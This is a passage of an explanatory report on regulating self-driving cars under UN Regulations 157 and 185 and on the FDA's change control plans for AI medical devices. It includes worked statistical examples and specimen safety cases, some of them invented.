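| A slower vehicle cuts in | Avoid a collision if the time remaining exceeds a formula |

The formula for the last case is

time to collision > v ÷ (2 × 6) + 0.35 seconds,

where v is the difference between the two vehicles' speeds in metres per second. It allows for a short delay followed by braking at 6 m/s². If a lorry travelling 10 m/s slower moves into the lane, the threshold is

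10 ÷ 12 + 0.35 = 1.18 seconds,

which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 metres. If the lorry leaves a gap of 12 metres and the car hits it, the car has failed the requirement, provided the lorry's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. If the gap is 11 metres, the car has to do only as well as a competent and careful human driver could. Annexes to the regulation set out track and road tests, and a testing organisation can check most of the limits with instruments.

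### Ten seconds to take over

When the system reaches the limits of what it can do, it issues a transition demand.

1. The system shows a visual signal, adds a sound or vibration, and switches off any film or game on the car's own displays.
2. It keeps driving. Within four seconds it makes the warning stronger, with vibration if the car is moving.
3. If the driver does not respond, it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", but no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. It may begin sooner only after a severe failure of the system or the vehicle.
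4. It turns on the hazard lights and slows down, normally at no more than 4 m/s², until the car stops in the safest place it can reach.
5. It then switches itself off, and the driver cannot use it again until they have restarted the car.

At 130 km/h the car covers 361 metres during the ten seconds and at least another

36.1² ÷ (2 × 4) = 163 metres

while it stops, or 524 metres in all. When the system knows in advance that it cannot continue, for example at a motorway exit, it must issue the demand early enough to come to a stop before that point. It therefore has to start more than half a kilometre away.

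A fallen load comes without such notice. The car's sensors have to cover only 150 metres ahead, less than half the distance the car travels in ten seconds, so it may reach the load before the driver has to respond. Regulation 157 therefore requires the system to keep avoiding collisions during the demand, whereas Uber's test car in Tempe withheld braking.

The system also has to check that someone is available to take over. It must find at least two signs of an alert driver, such as blinking or deliberate head movements, every 30 seconds. If it does not, it warns the driver, and if the warning goes unanswered for 15 seconds it issues a transition demand. The time from the driver's last sign of alertness to the start of the stopping manoeuvre can therefore reach

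30 + 15 + 10 = 55 seconds,

in which a car at 130 km/h travels about two kilometres. A driver who falls asleep is in much less danger than they would be in an ordinary car, as long as the system can handle everything it meets over those two kilometres.

### What the driver and the manufacturer answer for

Regulation 157 gives the driver few duties. They must sit in the driving seat with the belt fastened and stay fit to respond. The regulation governs vehicle approval and leaves national law to decide what the driver may do while the system is driving and which offences they could commit. The driver's legal position in the same approved car can therefore differ between countries.

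The manufacturer must guard against foreseeable misuse and tampering, and tell the approval authority about every modification to the approved type. The authority then decides whether the change needs further tests or a new approval. According to an annex, approval means that the authority finds the remaining risk acceptable for the vehicle to enter service, but safety over the system's lifetime "remains the responsibility of the manufacturer".

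A data recorder provides evidence of whether the driver or the system was in control. It logs when the system switches on and off, why it issued each transition demand, when the driver overrode it, and which software version was running. Its timestamps may be off by up to a second, in which a car at top speed travels 36 metres. When several events share a timestamp, the record must still show their order, which will often matter more than the exact time in a dispute over a handover.

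From the start, Regulation 157 required the manufacturer to meet numerical minimums, have a safety management system and explain in writing why the design was safe. The authority checked selected hazards in that explanation. A transition demand must leave "sufficient time" for a safe handover, so a manufacturer with evidence that its customers needed 14 seconds could not properly rely on the ten-second minimum.

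### Regulation 185 and its twin

The forum works under two treaties. Countries in the 1958 Agreement, including Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union, apply binding regulations and accept one another's type approvals. The United States, China and Canada take part through the 1998 Agreement, whose global technical regulations are templates that each country decides whether to adopt into its own law. Regulation 185 falls under the 1958 Agreement and Global Technical Regulation 26 under the 1998 Agreement. According to *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Global Tech, both rest on the same technical requirements. These cover any feature that performs the whole driving task within its operational design domain, from a motorway pilot that needs a person as backup to a robotaxi with no driving seat.

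Fixed limits would be hard to write for such a range of vehicles. A following distance suited to a motorway makes little sense for a delivery van in an alley. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum's March 2026 meeting that the new rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management system, safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks. The system must be free from unreasonable risk and perform at least as well as a competent and careful human driver, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026).

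Manufacturers may define that driver in different ways. One might build a mathematical model of an attentive driver and show that its system reacts sooner than the model. Another might list the behaviour it expects of a good driver and test for each item. Under draft guidance that the drafting group discussed in July 2026, neither approach is preferred, but manufacturers should explain their choice and allow for national differences in driving.

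The approval authority first audits the company's safety management system. The audit covers the company's safety policy, how it assigns responsibility for safety among its managers, how it manages risks and trains staff, and whether people have a channel for reporting problems. Under proposed guidance summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the company should measure how well this system works, separately from how well its cars drive.

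The authority then examines the manufacturer's test methods. Much of the evidence will come from simulation, because nobody can stage enough rare accidents on a track. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict criteria for credibility. In practice, the manufacturer needs to show that the simulator reproduces everything relevant to the claim it supports. Boeing's engineering simulator, for instance, left out the forces involved in turning the 737 MAX's trim wheel by hand, so it could not have supported a claim that pilots could turn the wheel at speed.

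The safety case brings this evidence together in a chain of claims, each supported by an argument and evidence, which an assessor checks for weaknesses. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by an American law firm, stresses that the safety case replaces any single "bright-line" measure of performance.

### A specimen safety case for the takeover time

Regulation 185 leaves the manufacturer to justify how long a user has to take over driving. Suppose a company's motorway feature works at up to 110 km/h and gives the user 15 seconds to take over. The company's main claim is that 15 seconds is long enough for users to resume driving safely, and that the car stays safe if they do not. The details and figures in this example are invented.

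| Claim | Argument | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A. Users can take over within 15 seconds | The participants resembled future customers and were doing the most absorbing thing the car allows. A takeover counted as complete only when they had checked the traffic and were steering steadily | 300 drivers aged 18 to 85 watched a film in a simulator until a demand interrupted them. The slowest took 13 seconds |
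| B. The simulator gives realistic times | People respond about as quickly in a real car | 60 of the drivers repeated the test on a closed track, and their average time differed by less than a second |
| C. The car drives safely during the 15 seconds | It keeps full control until the user is ready | Simulated, track and road tests with demands in rain, roadworks and dense traffic |
| D. The car stops safely if nobody responds | It needs no human help to reach the hard shoulder or, failing that, to stop in its lane | 2,000 simulated and 100 track tests of the stopping manoeuvre, with no dangerous stop |
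| E. The company will notice if claims A to D are wrong | Every demand leaves a record | A monthly count of unanswered demands, with a threshold that triggers a review |

An assessor might begin with claim A. No driver out of 300 needed more than 15 seconds. But by the same calculation as for road deaths in a British fleet, n trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. Here that is

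3 ÷ 300 = 1%.

If the company sells 10,000 cars and each issues one demand a week, there will be 520,000 demands a year, and as many as 5,200 could go unanswered. The company's choice between 13 and 15 seconds therefore matters less than what the car does after an unanswered demand. If one stopping manoeuvre in 1,000 were dangerous, the fleet would make about five dangerous stops a year.

Claim D does not rule out that rate. The company would need about

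3 ÷ (1/1,000) = 3,000

tests without a failure to show, with the same confidence, that fewer than one stop in 1,000 is dangerous. It has 2,100, and nearly all of them took place in a simulator whose credibility claim B supports only for human response times. The assessor could reasonably ask for more tests, and for evidence that the simulator models tyres and wet roads correctly.

The assessor might also object that people in an experiment expect something to happen, whereas a customer who has used the feature every day for a year may be as inattentive as the Tempe operator. The company could respond by testing long-term users, or by lowering the threshold in claim E until it has data from real journeys. A ten-second minimum would never have prompted this discussion, but it would have been much easier to enforce against a company that had tested nobody.

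The amount of evidence required will depend heavily on the assessor. In April 2026 the European Commission proposed guidance on testing a car's fallback response. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), it encourages the manufacturer to explain its choice of scenarios and justify how many it used, but the revised text dropped references to numbers of users and to statistical methods for judging sample size. A company could present a study of 30 people in which everyone responded in time, even though a true failure rate of about 10% could produce the same result. An assessor with statistical training would notice this, but the guidance would not require the company to do the calculation.

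Countries in the 1958 Agreement accept one another's approvals, so one authority's judgement also counts abroad. In January 2026 Switzerland asked whether the competence requirements for authorities also applied to those receiving an approval, and Britain replied that they applied only to those granting one, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). A country could therefore have to admit a car based on an argument that its own experts had never assessed. The forum has set up workshops, chaired jointly by Canada, France and Japan, to help authorities apply the rules consistently.

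### Monitoring after approval

Regulation 185 requires the manufacturer to keep testing the safety case against what happens on the road. The manufacturer must monitor its vehicles in service and report significant safety events to the authority, so it has a continuing duty to find out about new risks.

Crashes are too rare to give early warning, so manufacturers will also track events that tend to precede them. GlobalAutoRegs summarises research, presented by the European Commission in October 2026, on how well simple measures separate crashes from normal driving. It used recordings of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, an American study of ordinary drivers. Given a randomly chosen crash and a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving, distance to the vehicle ahead would rank the crash as riskier 88.3% of the time and time to collision 83.2%, compared with 50% by chance. Such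 measures are useful for comparing fleets or software versions, but much less useful for predicting individual crashes, because normal driving is so much more common that most alarms would be false. The data also come from human drivers, and an automated system may have accidents of other kinds.

What a company must report depends on the definitions. Regulation 185 uses the term "mitigated risk condition" for the safer state that a vehicle should reach, usually by stopping, when it cannot continue its journey. The company must report any failure to reach it. But a paper from the engineering body SAE, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), points out that the text requires no such report if the vehicle stops in an unsafe place or endangers others on the way there. A robotaxi that parked just beyond a blind bend would still count as having reached the condition. In July 2026 the drafting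 group postponed the question of stopping places that contribute to a collision until its next phase of work.

Unlike a human driver's error, a software fault can also affect thousands of vehicles at once. In October the European Commission proposed requiring manufacturers to have an emergency recovery plan for fleet-wide failures, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

Each vehicle must record safety-relevant data, as under Regulation 157. Proposed guidance described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let investigators retrieve the data through a publicly documented interface, and the car's display would show when a feature had switched on and off. A driver could then check the record without asking the manufacturer, although data protection law might restrict access to the exact times.

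### Legal status in December 2026

Regulation 185 is not yet in force, despite the forum's vote. UN News reported in June that it would take effect in about a month, but the United Nations (2026) notified governments of the draft on 30 July and gave them six months to object. If more than one-fifth of the parties to the 1958 Agreement object by the end of January 2027, the regulation fails. Otherwise it enters into force then, except in countries that have objected or have said they will not apply it yet. Until it enters into force, no authority can grant an approval under it, and Regulation 157 remains the UN's only binding regulation for cars that drive themselves.

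Global Technical Regulation 26 did not need such a period, but it does not bind manufacturers until a country puts it into national law. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each party to the 1998 Agreement is expected to begin that process and to notify the forum in writing if it finds it cannot adopt the text.

The guidance document that will explain both sets of rules is also unfinished. The forum took up a draft in November 2026 and may adopt it in March 2027. A new working group meets for the first time on 7 December in The Hague and has until January 2029 to propose amendments.

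### When a handover begins and ends

Experts met in Sydney from 6 to 9 October 2026 to plan those amendments. Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a road safety group, submitted a series of papers on the handover from car to person. They argued that the adopted text does not clearly define when a handover begins if the car initiates it. A car might tell its user that the motorway will end in two minutes and later ask them to take over. If the handover starts with the first message, much of the user's time could run out before the car asks them to do anything. The five proposed that advance notice should not count as the start, and that the car should suspend films and other entertainment only when the handover itself begins.

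They propose a more complicated end to a handover, in which the car would gradually reduce its control as the person took over, and could increase it again if the car began to move unsafely. If the person was not ready when the time ran out, the car would cancel the handover, bring itself to a safer state and tell the person why.

This is probably safer than switching the system off instantly, since a driver who has just looked up from a film may steer too sharply. But for a few seconds the driver and the system both control the car, while under a law such as Britain's, responsibility has to pass from one to the other at a specific moment. Suppose the driver begins to steer, the system takes back some control, and the car hits a motorcycle a second later. The recorder might show both inputs, but someone would still have to decide who was driving.

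The handover also depends on whether the person is "suitably engaged". The same five participants proposed three changes to the test for this:

- The person must be physically able to reach and operate the controls. This would replace a requirement to touch the steering wheel.
- They may look at several places relevant to driving, such as the mirrors and the road ahead, instead of a single area.
- They must already have responded appropriately to the handover.

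The third change is the most important. A camera can show that someone is facing the road, but not that they understand what is happening there. An appropriate response, such as slowing for a queue, is better evidence of understanding, though on an empty road there may be little to respond to.

### People at a distance

A paper Britain submitted in Sydney sorts remote support into four categories. The last column shows how they apply to the supervisor of the delivery robots in the hypothetical pavement accident.

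| Category | What the remote person does | Who or what drives | Delivery robot example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated feature until someone lifts the restriction | Nobody, once the robot has stopped | She takes a faulty robot out of service |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles | The system | She watches twelve robots on a screen |
| Remote assistance | Supplies information | The system | She tells a robot that the object ahead is a cardboard box |
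| Remote driving | Performs the driving task | The remote person | She steers a robot around roadworks |

One person could fill all four roles within an hour and have different duties in each. Britain suggested agreeing on the categories and definitions first, without new requirements. It postponed the question of what a vehicle should do when expected remote help doesn't arrive. An approval authority would want an answer before accepting a safety case that relied on such help, because a single network failure could leave a whole fleet waiting.

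### Driving systems approved separately from the car

Suppliers of tyres, lamps and glass can already have their products approved separately from the vehicles that use them. Britain and its Vehicle Certification Agency considered whether a developer of driving software could do the same under Regulation 185. An authority could then audit the developer once instead of repeating the audit for every car model that used its system.

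A driving system is harder to separate from a car than a tyre is. Regulation 157 requires details of where each sensor sits, what material surrounds it and how far its angle may vary, since a slightly different bumper can change what a radar detects. If a carmaker moved a camera by two centimetres and the software then missed a cyclist, the carmaker and the software developer could blame each other. The British paper listed problems including unclear legal responsibility, difficulty in dividing the requirements and the risk that companies would withhold information from each other. It suggested a flexible arrangement in which the two companies would share the requirements for a safety management system and testing would still take place in complete vehicles.

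That would help, but it would not settle who has to act when something goes wrong. One solution would be for a single company to answer to the authority for the complete vehicle and recover its costs from the other company by contract. Britain's Act already does something similar by requiring one named self-driving entity for each car.

### Systems that are hard to trace

Japan raised the problem of "end-to-end" systems, in which a single AI model performs the entire driving task, from interpreting camera images to choosing how to move. These systems can adapt to unfamiliar traffic and depend less on detailed maps, which makes them cheaper to introduce in new places. But engineers may be unable to tell why the model made a decision, reproduce that decision, or find the root cause of an accident.

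The NTSB could explain the Tempe crash because Uber's system recorded each time it reclassified Elaine Herzberg and each path it predicted for her. A model without separate stages for recognising objects and predicting their movement might leave investigators with only video and a record of steering and braking. Designers can train a model to output what it detects, but that output may not match what determined the car's actions.

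A safety case for an end-to-end system would probably need to rely more on results across many situations and less on an explanation of how each part works. Even then, a manufacturer that could not find the cause of a crash would have trouble showing that its next update had fixed the problem. Japan proposed that the experts identify the issues and discuss whether such systems need their own requirements before considering amendments.

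The Netherlands made a broader proposal to the forum's separate group on AI on 26 and 27 October. It would require companies to have an AI management system alongside their systems for safety, cybersecurity and software updates. The AI management system would govern how a company collects data, develops and tests its models, controls changes and monitors the results. According to a summary by GlobalAutoRegs, this approach would avoid special tests for AI products and repeat approval of a model after each update.

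Dropping that second approval would save the most time and carry the most risk. A company that found a dangerous fault could correct it within days. But retraining a model to handle roadworks better might also change how it responds to cyclists, and the authority would depend on the company's own staff to notice, as the FAA depended on Boeing's. EASA's approach to retrained models in aircraft is stricter. The Dutch proposal would be easier to defend if companies had to submit certain kinds of update for approval and authorities regularly retested updated cars themselves.

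### Demands for more detail

Some of the missing detail concerns enforcement. In another paper for the Sydney meeting, Britain found that some requirements in Regulation 185 had no matching assessment provision, and vice versa. A manufacturer could therefore have a duty without any authority having been told how to check it.

China supports the new rules, but its representative told the forum's working party in January 2026 that the corresponding Chinese regulation builds on the draft global text with more detailed provisions to suit the country's regulatory system. A manufacturer selling in both Europe and China may therefore have to write a safety case and also meet specific national requirements.

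In the United States the obstacle is federal law, which requires every vehicle safety standard to be "stated in objective terms" because manufacturers certify their own vehicles and need to know beforehand whether they comply. In 1972 a federal appeals court sent back part of a standard on automatic restraints, such as airbags, because it did not define the crash-test dummy precisely enough for different testers to get the same result. A rule that a safety case must convince an assessor would be much harder to defend in court than a dummy specification. NHTSA could require manufacturers to have a safety case that covers listed topics, since anyone can check whether a document exists, but this would not establish that its argument was sound.

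For now the agency is working on guidance instead. In July 2026 it invited comments, due by 31 July 2027, on an update to its voluntary guidance on automated driving. The update may include chapters on safety management systems, safety cases and remote assistance. American manufacturers may write much the same safety cases as their European competitors, but no federal official would have to approve the safety cases before the cars went on sale.

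## Medical software that changes after approval: the FDA's change control plans

Vehicle regulators are still working out which software updates need a new approval. For medical devices, the US Congress settled much of the question in December 2022, when it allowed manufacturers to seek approval for future changes along with the device. The manufacturer writes a "predetermined change control plan", which describes the changes it intends to make and the tests each must pass. If the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those changes without further approval. Without a plan, it generally needs a new submission for every change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, including most retraining of an AI model.

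### Locked, retrained and continuously learning software

If software that marks possible fractures on wrist X-rays has a locked model, the same X-ray produces the same result until someone installs a new version. If the company retrains the model periodically, engineers train a new version on recent X-rays, test it and release it, and the model stays locked between releases. If the software learns continuously, it changes its own model during use, and nobody reviews each change beforehand. Matthias's lift learned continuously. Most AI devices that the FDA has authorised use fixed algorithms, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026).

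Locking a model does not keep its accuracy constant. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* explains that changes in patients, clinical practice and measuring equipment gradually erode the accuracy of a static model. This is performance drift, and a hospital can easily miss it. Suppose the wrist software found 90% of fractures when it was new, and a hospital later checks 100 confirmed fractures and learns that the software found 86. The standard error is

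√(0.9 × 0.1 ÷ 100) = 0.03, or 3 percentage points,

so chance alone would often produce any result from 84 to 96. The hospital would need several hundred confirmed fractures to detect a moderate decline, and a missed fracture may come to light only if the patient returns in pain.

Retraining can correct drift but can also introduce new errors. The FDA is more permissive about retraining than EASA is in aviation. It will consider plans in which software makes the changes automatically, and suggests that manufacturers limit how far such changes can go.

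### Who may approve a change

Section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows the FDA to approve a change control plan only if the device is safe and effective without any of the planned changes. A company therefore cannot bring a weak product to market by promising to improve it. The FDA may also require the plan to include labelling, performance requirements, and a duty to notify if the device does not work as intended.

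Many devices reach the American market because they are "substantially equivalent" to an earlier device, called the predicate. A planned change must preserve that equivalence. A company that uses a device with a change plan as the predicate for another device must compare against the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one changed under the plan. This prevents a series of small, unreviewed changes from becoming the new baseline.

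Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer approves each change within it, without needing sign-off from the FDA or the hospital. The manufacturer's staff must review and document the change and follow the company's quality system, the medical equivalent of a safety management system. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out the details, but it is guidance and, unlike the statute, does not bind manufacturers.

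### The three parts of a plan

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test. These changes may improve accuracy through retraining, add compatible equipment such as another make of scanner, or improve performance for a group of patients already within the device's approved use. The manufacturer must state whether people or software will make each change, how often it will be made, and whether every customer will get the same version. A local change might suit one hospital's patients, but a doctor who works at two hospitals would then use two different versions of the device under the same name.

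The second part, the modification protocol, sets out how the manufacturer will make and test each change. It covers four subjects:

- **Data.** The manufacturer explains how it will collect new data, establish the correct diagnosis for each case, and keep test data away from the developers. Test data should generally come from different sites than the training data.
- **Retraining.** It identifies which parts of the model may change and what will trigger retraining, such as a fixed date or evidence of drift.
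- **Evaluation.** It fixes the measures, statistical tests and acceptance limits in advance, and compares each new version with both the original and the most recent one.
- **Release.** It describes how it will install the update, inform users, revise the labelling and monitor the results.

The comparison with the original matters because small losses accumulate. If a company compared each version only with the previous one, five updates could each lower sensitivity by two percentage points and leave the device ten points less sensitive than the version the FDA reviewed.

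In the third part, the impact assessment, the manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change and explains how the protocol will control the risks. The manufacturer must also consider the combined effect of the changes, because a new camera and a retrained model, for example, might each be harmless alone but produce errors together.

### What lies outside a plan

A plan cannot change a device's intended use. In one of the FDA's hypothetical examples, software helps primary care providers assess skin lesions. Its plan allows the company to make the software work with additional smartphones whose cameras meet a minimum specification. The company would need a new submission to make it work with thermal cameras, which the plan does not mention, or to sell a version directly to patients, who could not check the advice as a professional could.

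The manufacturer must also follow the method it promised. In another FDA example, a company makes exactly the change it planned to software that recommends ventilator settings, but has to use a different reference standard (the method of establishing the right answer) from the one in its protocol. The company then needs a new submission, even if the new standard is better. Releasing the change without one would generally make the device "adulterated" and "misbranded" in law, and the FDA could ask a court to order the device seized or stop its sale.

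### Three updates to a wrist X-ray tool

Suppose the FDA has cleared the wrist software to help emergency doctors examine adults. The software marks 90 of every 100 fractured wrists (90% sensitivity) and leaves 85 of every 100 unbroken wrists unmarked (85% specificity). The tool and all the figures here are invented.

The company's plan allows it to retrain the model once a year on new X-rays of adults, in order to reduce false alarms. The new version and the original must both read the same 1,000 fresh X-rays, 400 with a fracture and 600 without, from hospitals that supplied no training data. Three radiologists establish the correct answer for each. The plan sets two limits:

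1. Sensitivity must not fall by 3 percentage points or more. The whole 95% confidence interval for the change must lie above −3.
2. Specificity must improve. The whole interval must lie above 0.

Let b be the number of X-rays that only the new version reads correctly, c the number that only the original reads correctly, and n the total. Then

change = (b − c) ÷ n,

and the interval extends on either side of the change by about

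1.96 × √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n.

| Update | Measure | b | c | n | Change, in points | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Sensitivity | 14 | 10 | 400 | +1.0 | −1.4 to +3.4 | Pass |
| First | Specificity | 40 | 16 | 600 | +4.0 | +1.6 to +6.4 | Pass |
| Second | Sensitivity | 12 | 20 | 400 | −2.0 | −4.8 to +0.8 | Fail |
| Second | Specificity | 50 | 14 | 600 | +6.0 | +3.4 to +8.6 | Pass |

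The first update passes both tests, so the company can release it. If the test results hold in a hospital that X-rays 10,000 wrists a year, 2,000 of them broken, missed fractures would fall from 200 to 180 a year and false alarms from 1,200 to 880.

The second update's measured loss of 2 points is below the 3-point limit, but the update fails because the true loss could be as large as 4.8 points. The company must record the failure and withhold the update. It may repeat the test only if it finds a cause unrelated to the plan, such as a fault that corrupted the image files. To relax the limit to 5 points after seeing the result, it must go back to the FDA.

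Some hospitals might have wanted the second update. Compared with the original, it would miss about 40 more fractures a year but raise 480 fewer false alarms, which could save an overworked department many hours. The company and the FDA decided how to weigh those outcomes when they agreed on the limits, before anyone knew the results.

The company then trains a third version on X-rays of children and measures a sensitivity of 93%. Despite this result, the version falls outside the plan because the FDA cleared the tool only for adults. Children's bones have growth plates that can resemble fractures, and the agreed tests never covered them.

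| Step | Who decides | Who answers |
|---|---|---|
| Setting the limits | The company proposes them and the FDA authorises them | The company for its evidence; the FDA, as a public authority, for accepting the limits |
| Retraining and testing | The company | The company, to the FDA |
| Releasing the first update | The company | The company, to the FDA and potentially to injured patients |
| Installing it | The hospital, if the company offers a choice | The hospital, for informing its doctors and checking that the tool works with its equipment |
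| Diagnosing a patient | The doctor | The doctor, for taking reasonable care, and usually the hospital as employer |
| Withholding the second update | The company, under the terms of the plan | The company, to the FDA, if it releases the update anyway |
| Extending the tool to children | The FDA, after a new submission | The company for its evidence; a doctor who uses the adult tool on a child beforehand, for that choice |

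The hospital has the weakest position in this arrangement because it answers to its patients for a tool whose behaviour another organisation can change. The FDA asks manufacturers whether users will be able to read the new labelling before an update or decline the update, but it does not require either.

### A real update

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024, together with a change control plan. In *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis*, Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the second version, which adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of these is missing, the software uses the first version instead. Some of the authors work for IMVARIA.

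Both versions were tested on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The new version detected the disease in 37 of the 83, compared with 34 for the original, and correctly ruled it out in 191 of the other 217, compared with 188. These gains were too small to rule out chance. But the plan required only that the new version meet the original device's performance thresholds and perform no more than 10 percentage points worse than the original. The interval for the change in sensitivity ran from −1.2 to +9.1 points, so the update passed comfortably.

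A 10-point margin is generous for a device that found only 41% of cases in this group to begin with. The test also reused the patients whose results had supported the original authorisation. They had not contributed to the training data, but a company that tests repeatedly on one group can gradually fit its product to that group's peculiarities. The FDA asks manufacturers who reuse test data how they will prevent this. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that they did not independently validate the update again, and argue that a fresh clinical study for every revision would be far less efficient. That argument is reasonable for a modest update, but it weakens with each further version tested on the same patients.

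### When a clinician follows or overrides the software

The FDA decides whether a device may be sold, and the clinician decides what to do for the patient. Neither section 515C nor the FDA's guidance on change control plans sets out when a clinician should accept a device's advice. If a patient sues for negligence, the court will ask whether the clinician took reasonable care, so a clinician can be found negligent for following the software or for overriding it.

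On the high-quality scans for which its maker intends Fibresolve, Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues found that about 40% of the second version's positive results and 17% of its negative results were wrong. A doctor who started treatment on a positive result alone would often treat patients for a disease they didn't have, and one who relied on a negative result to rule the disease out would miss some patients who had it. Among patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions found only 11.8% of cases. A doctor who knows this figure has a strong reason to disregard a negative result in such a patient, but if the doctor has never seen it, responsibility shifts towards whoever failed to provide it.

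An update can change what a result means without changing how it looks on the screen. With the original wrist software, the hospital gets 1,800 correct marks and 1,200 false alarms a year, so a mark means a

1,800 ÷ 3,000 = 60%

chance of a fracture. After the first update, it means a

1,820 ÷ 2,700 = 67%

chance. A doctor who has learned from experience to discount the marks may now discount them too much. The FDA therefore recommends that manufacturers update the labelling with a description of each change and the device's current performance. The information still has to reach the doctor on a night shift, and that is mainly the hospital's job.

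A doctor may see no fracture on an X-ray that the software has marked. If she looks again, examines the wrist and records why she disagrees, she has probably taken reasonable care even if the bone turns out to be broken. If she dismisses the mark without checking it, her decision will be harder to defend. Equally, a patient who cannot move his wrist after a fall needs further examination even if the software has marked nothing, because the software misses one fracture in ten.

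These expectations are fair only if she has time to meet them. If a hospital buys the software to halve the time spent on each X-ray but tells doctors to check every result independently, it turns those doctors into liability sinks.

### How many devices have plans, and who checks them afterwards

Most manufacturers do not use change control plans. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 such devices that the FDA authorised in 2024 and found plans for 28 (16.7%), 15 of them in radiology. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) also found that most manufacturers of AI devices do not use the plans, in *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, and that the researchers consider this a "missed opportunity" to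 improve performance.

A device without a plan may still be kept up to date, because its manufacturer can submit changes individually and make minor ones without a submission. But the company may instead leave an ageing model in place because replacing it is too much trouble. Plans help only with changes that the company can foresee when it applies, which *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* identifies as a serious limit for innovative devices. The EU AI Act contains a similar exception for changes planned in advance.

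Little public evidence exists about how devices perform after release. Rawan Abulibdeh of the University of Toronto and colleagues searched trial registers and publications for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by 5 December 2025. They could link only 2.5% to a registered prospective trial (which follows patients forward in time) and found evaluations of clinical effectiveness for just three devices, according to HealthDay's *Huge gap exists between regulatory authorization clinical validation of AI medical devices* (2026).

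This study counted only trials, so the other devices may still be checked through routine monitoring. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* quotes the researchers as saying that the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", since manufacturers also report to the agency privately. But clinicians cannot use those private reports when deciding whether to trust a device. The researchers want manufacturers of medium- and high-risk AI devices to register prospective trials in advance.

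### The manufacturer as judge of its own changes

The main objection to change control plans is that the manufacturer collects the data, runs the test, declares that its product has passed and profits from the release. Boeing's delegated staff faced a similar conflict of interest. The FDA may not see the details of an update until it inspects the company or receives the company's next submission. Even then, it does not intend to reassess whether a change made under the plan was adequate.

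Defenders can reply that the manufacturer applies a standard it no longer controls. The FDA reviews the limits before the results exist, so the company cannot pick the measure that makes its new version look best. The FAA, by contrast, never tested Boeing's four-second assumption. The manufacturer must also keep records that inspectors can examine, and it risks losing the right to sell the device if it departs from its plan.

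The reply is convincing for the wrist software, where the second update failed on a calculation that anyone with the data could repeat. It is weaker where the company retains discretion, for example in choosing which hospitals supply the test cases or deciding whether a failure had an unrelated cause. Regulators could reduce that discretion by having an independent body hold the test data and run each new version on it. This would take time and money, but much less than a full review.

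Manufacturers may also use another AI system for part of the judging. A company with hundreds of candidate versions might use a language model to grade their answers and select the best version. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance requires a justified reference standard and separate test data but sets no accuracy standard for an AI judge. If the judge favours answers that sound confident, the selected version may be more persuasive without being more accurate. The paper proposes that manufacturers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update chosen this way, but acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether this is practical.

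### FDA policy in December 2026

The FDA first discussed planned changes to AI devices in 2019, issued draft guidance in April 2023 and completed it in December 2024. The current version is a reissue from August 2025. The FDA's separate *Predetermined Change Control Plans for Medical Devices* would extend similar advice to all kinds of devices, but it was still a draft in May 2026. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has also published guidance on change control plans for software, with the aim of bringing national rules closer together, according to Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans*.

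The FDA has been less definite about monitoring after release. *From Bench to Bedside* describes draft FDA guidance from 2025 that discusses plans to detect drift in the data a device receives and to respond to safety problems. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the agency listed AI among its priorities for new guidance in fiscal year 2027.

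Generative AI, which produces text or images instead of choosing from fixed answers, is the hardest case for change control plans. A company can count the wrist software's errors because the software either marks a fracture or does not, but a treatment summary written by generative AI can be accurate in every sentence and still omit an essential fact. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* reported in April 2026 that the FDA had authorised no generative AI devices.

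On 18 August the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on how to assess the risks of such devices, evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards. It proposes to judge risk on two scales, how independently the device acts and how serious an error would be. EASA's levels for aviation measure only the first. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the two scales in principle but asks the agency to refine them. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists.

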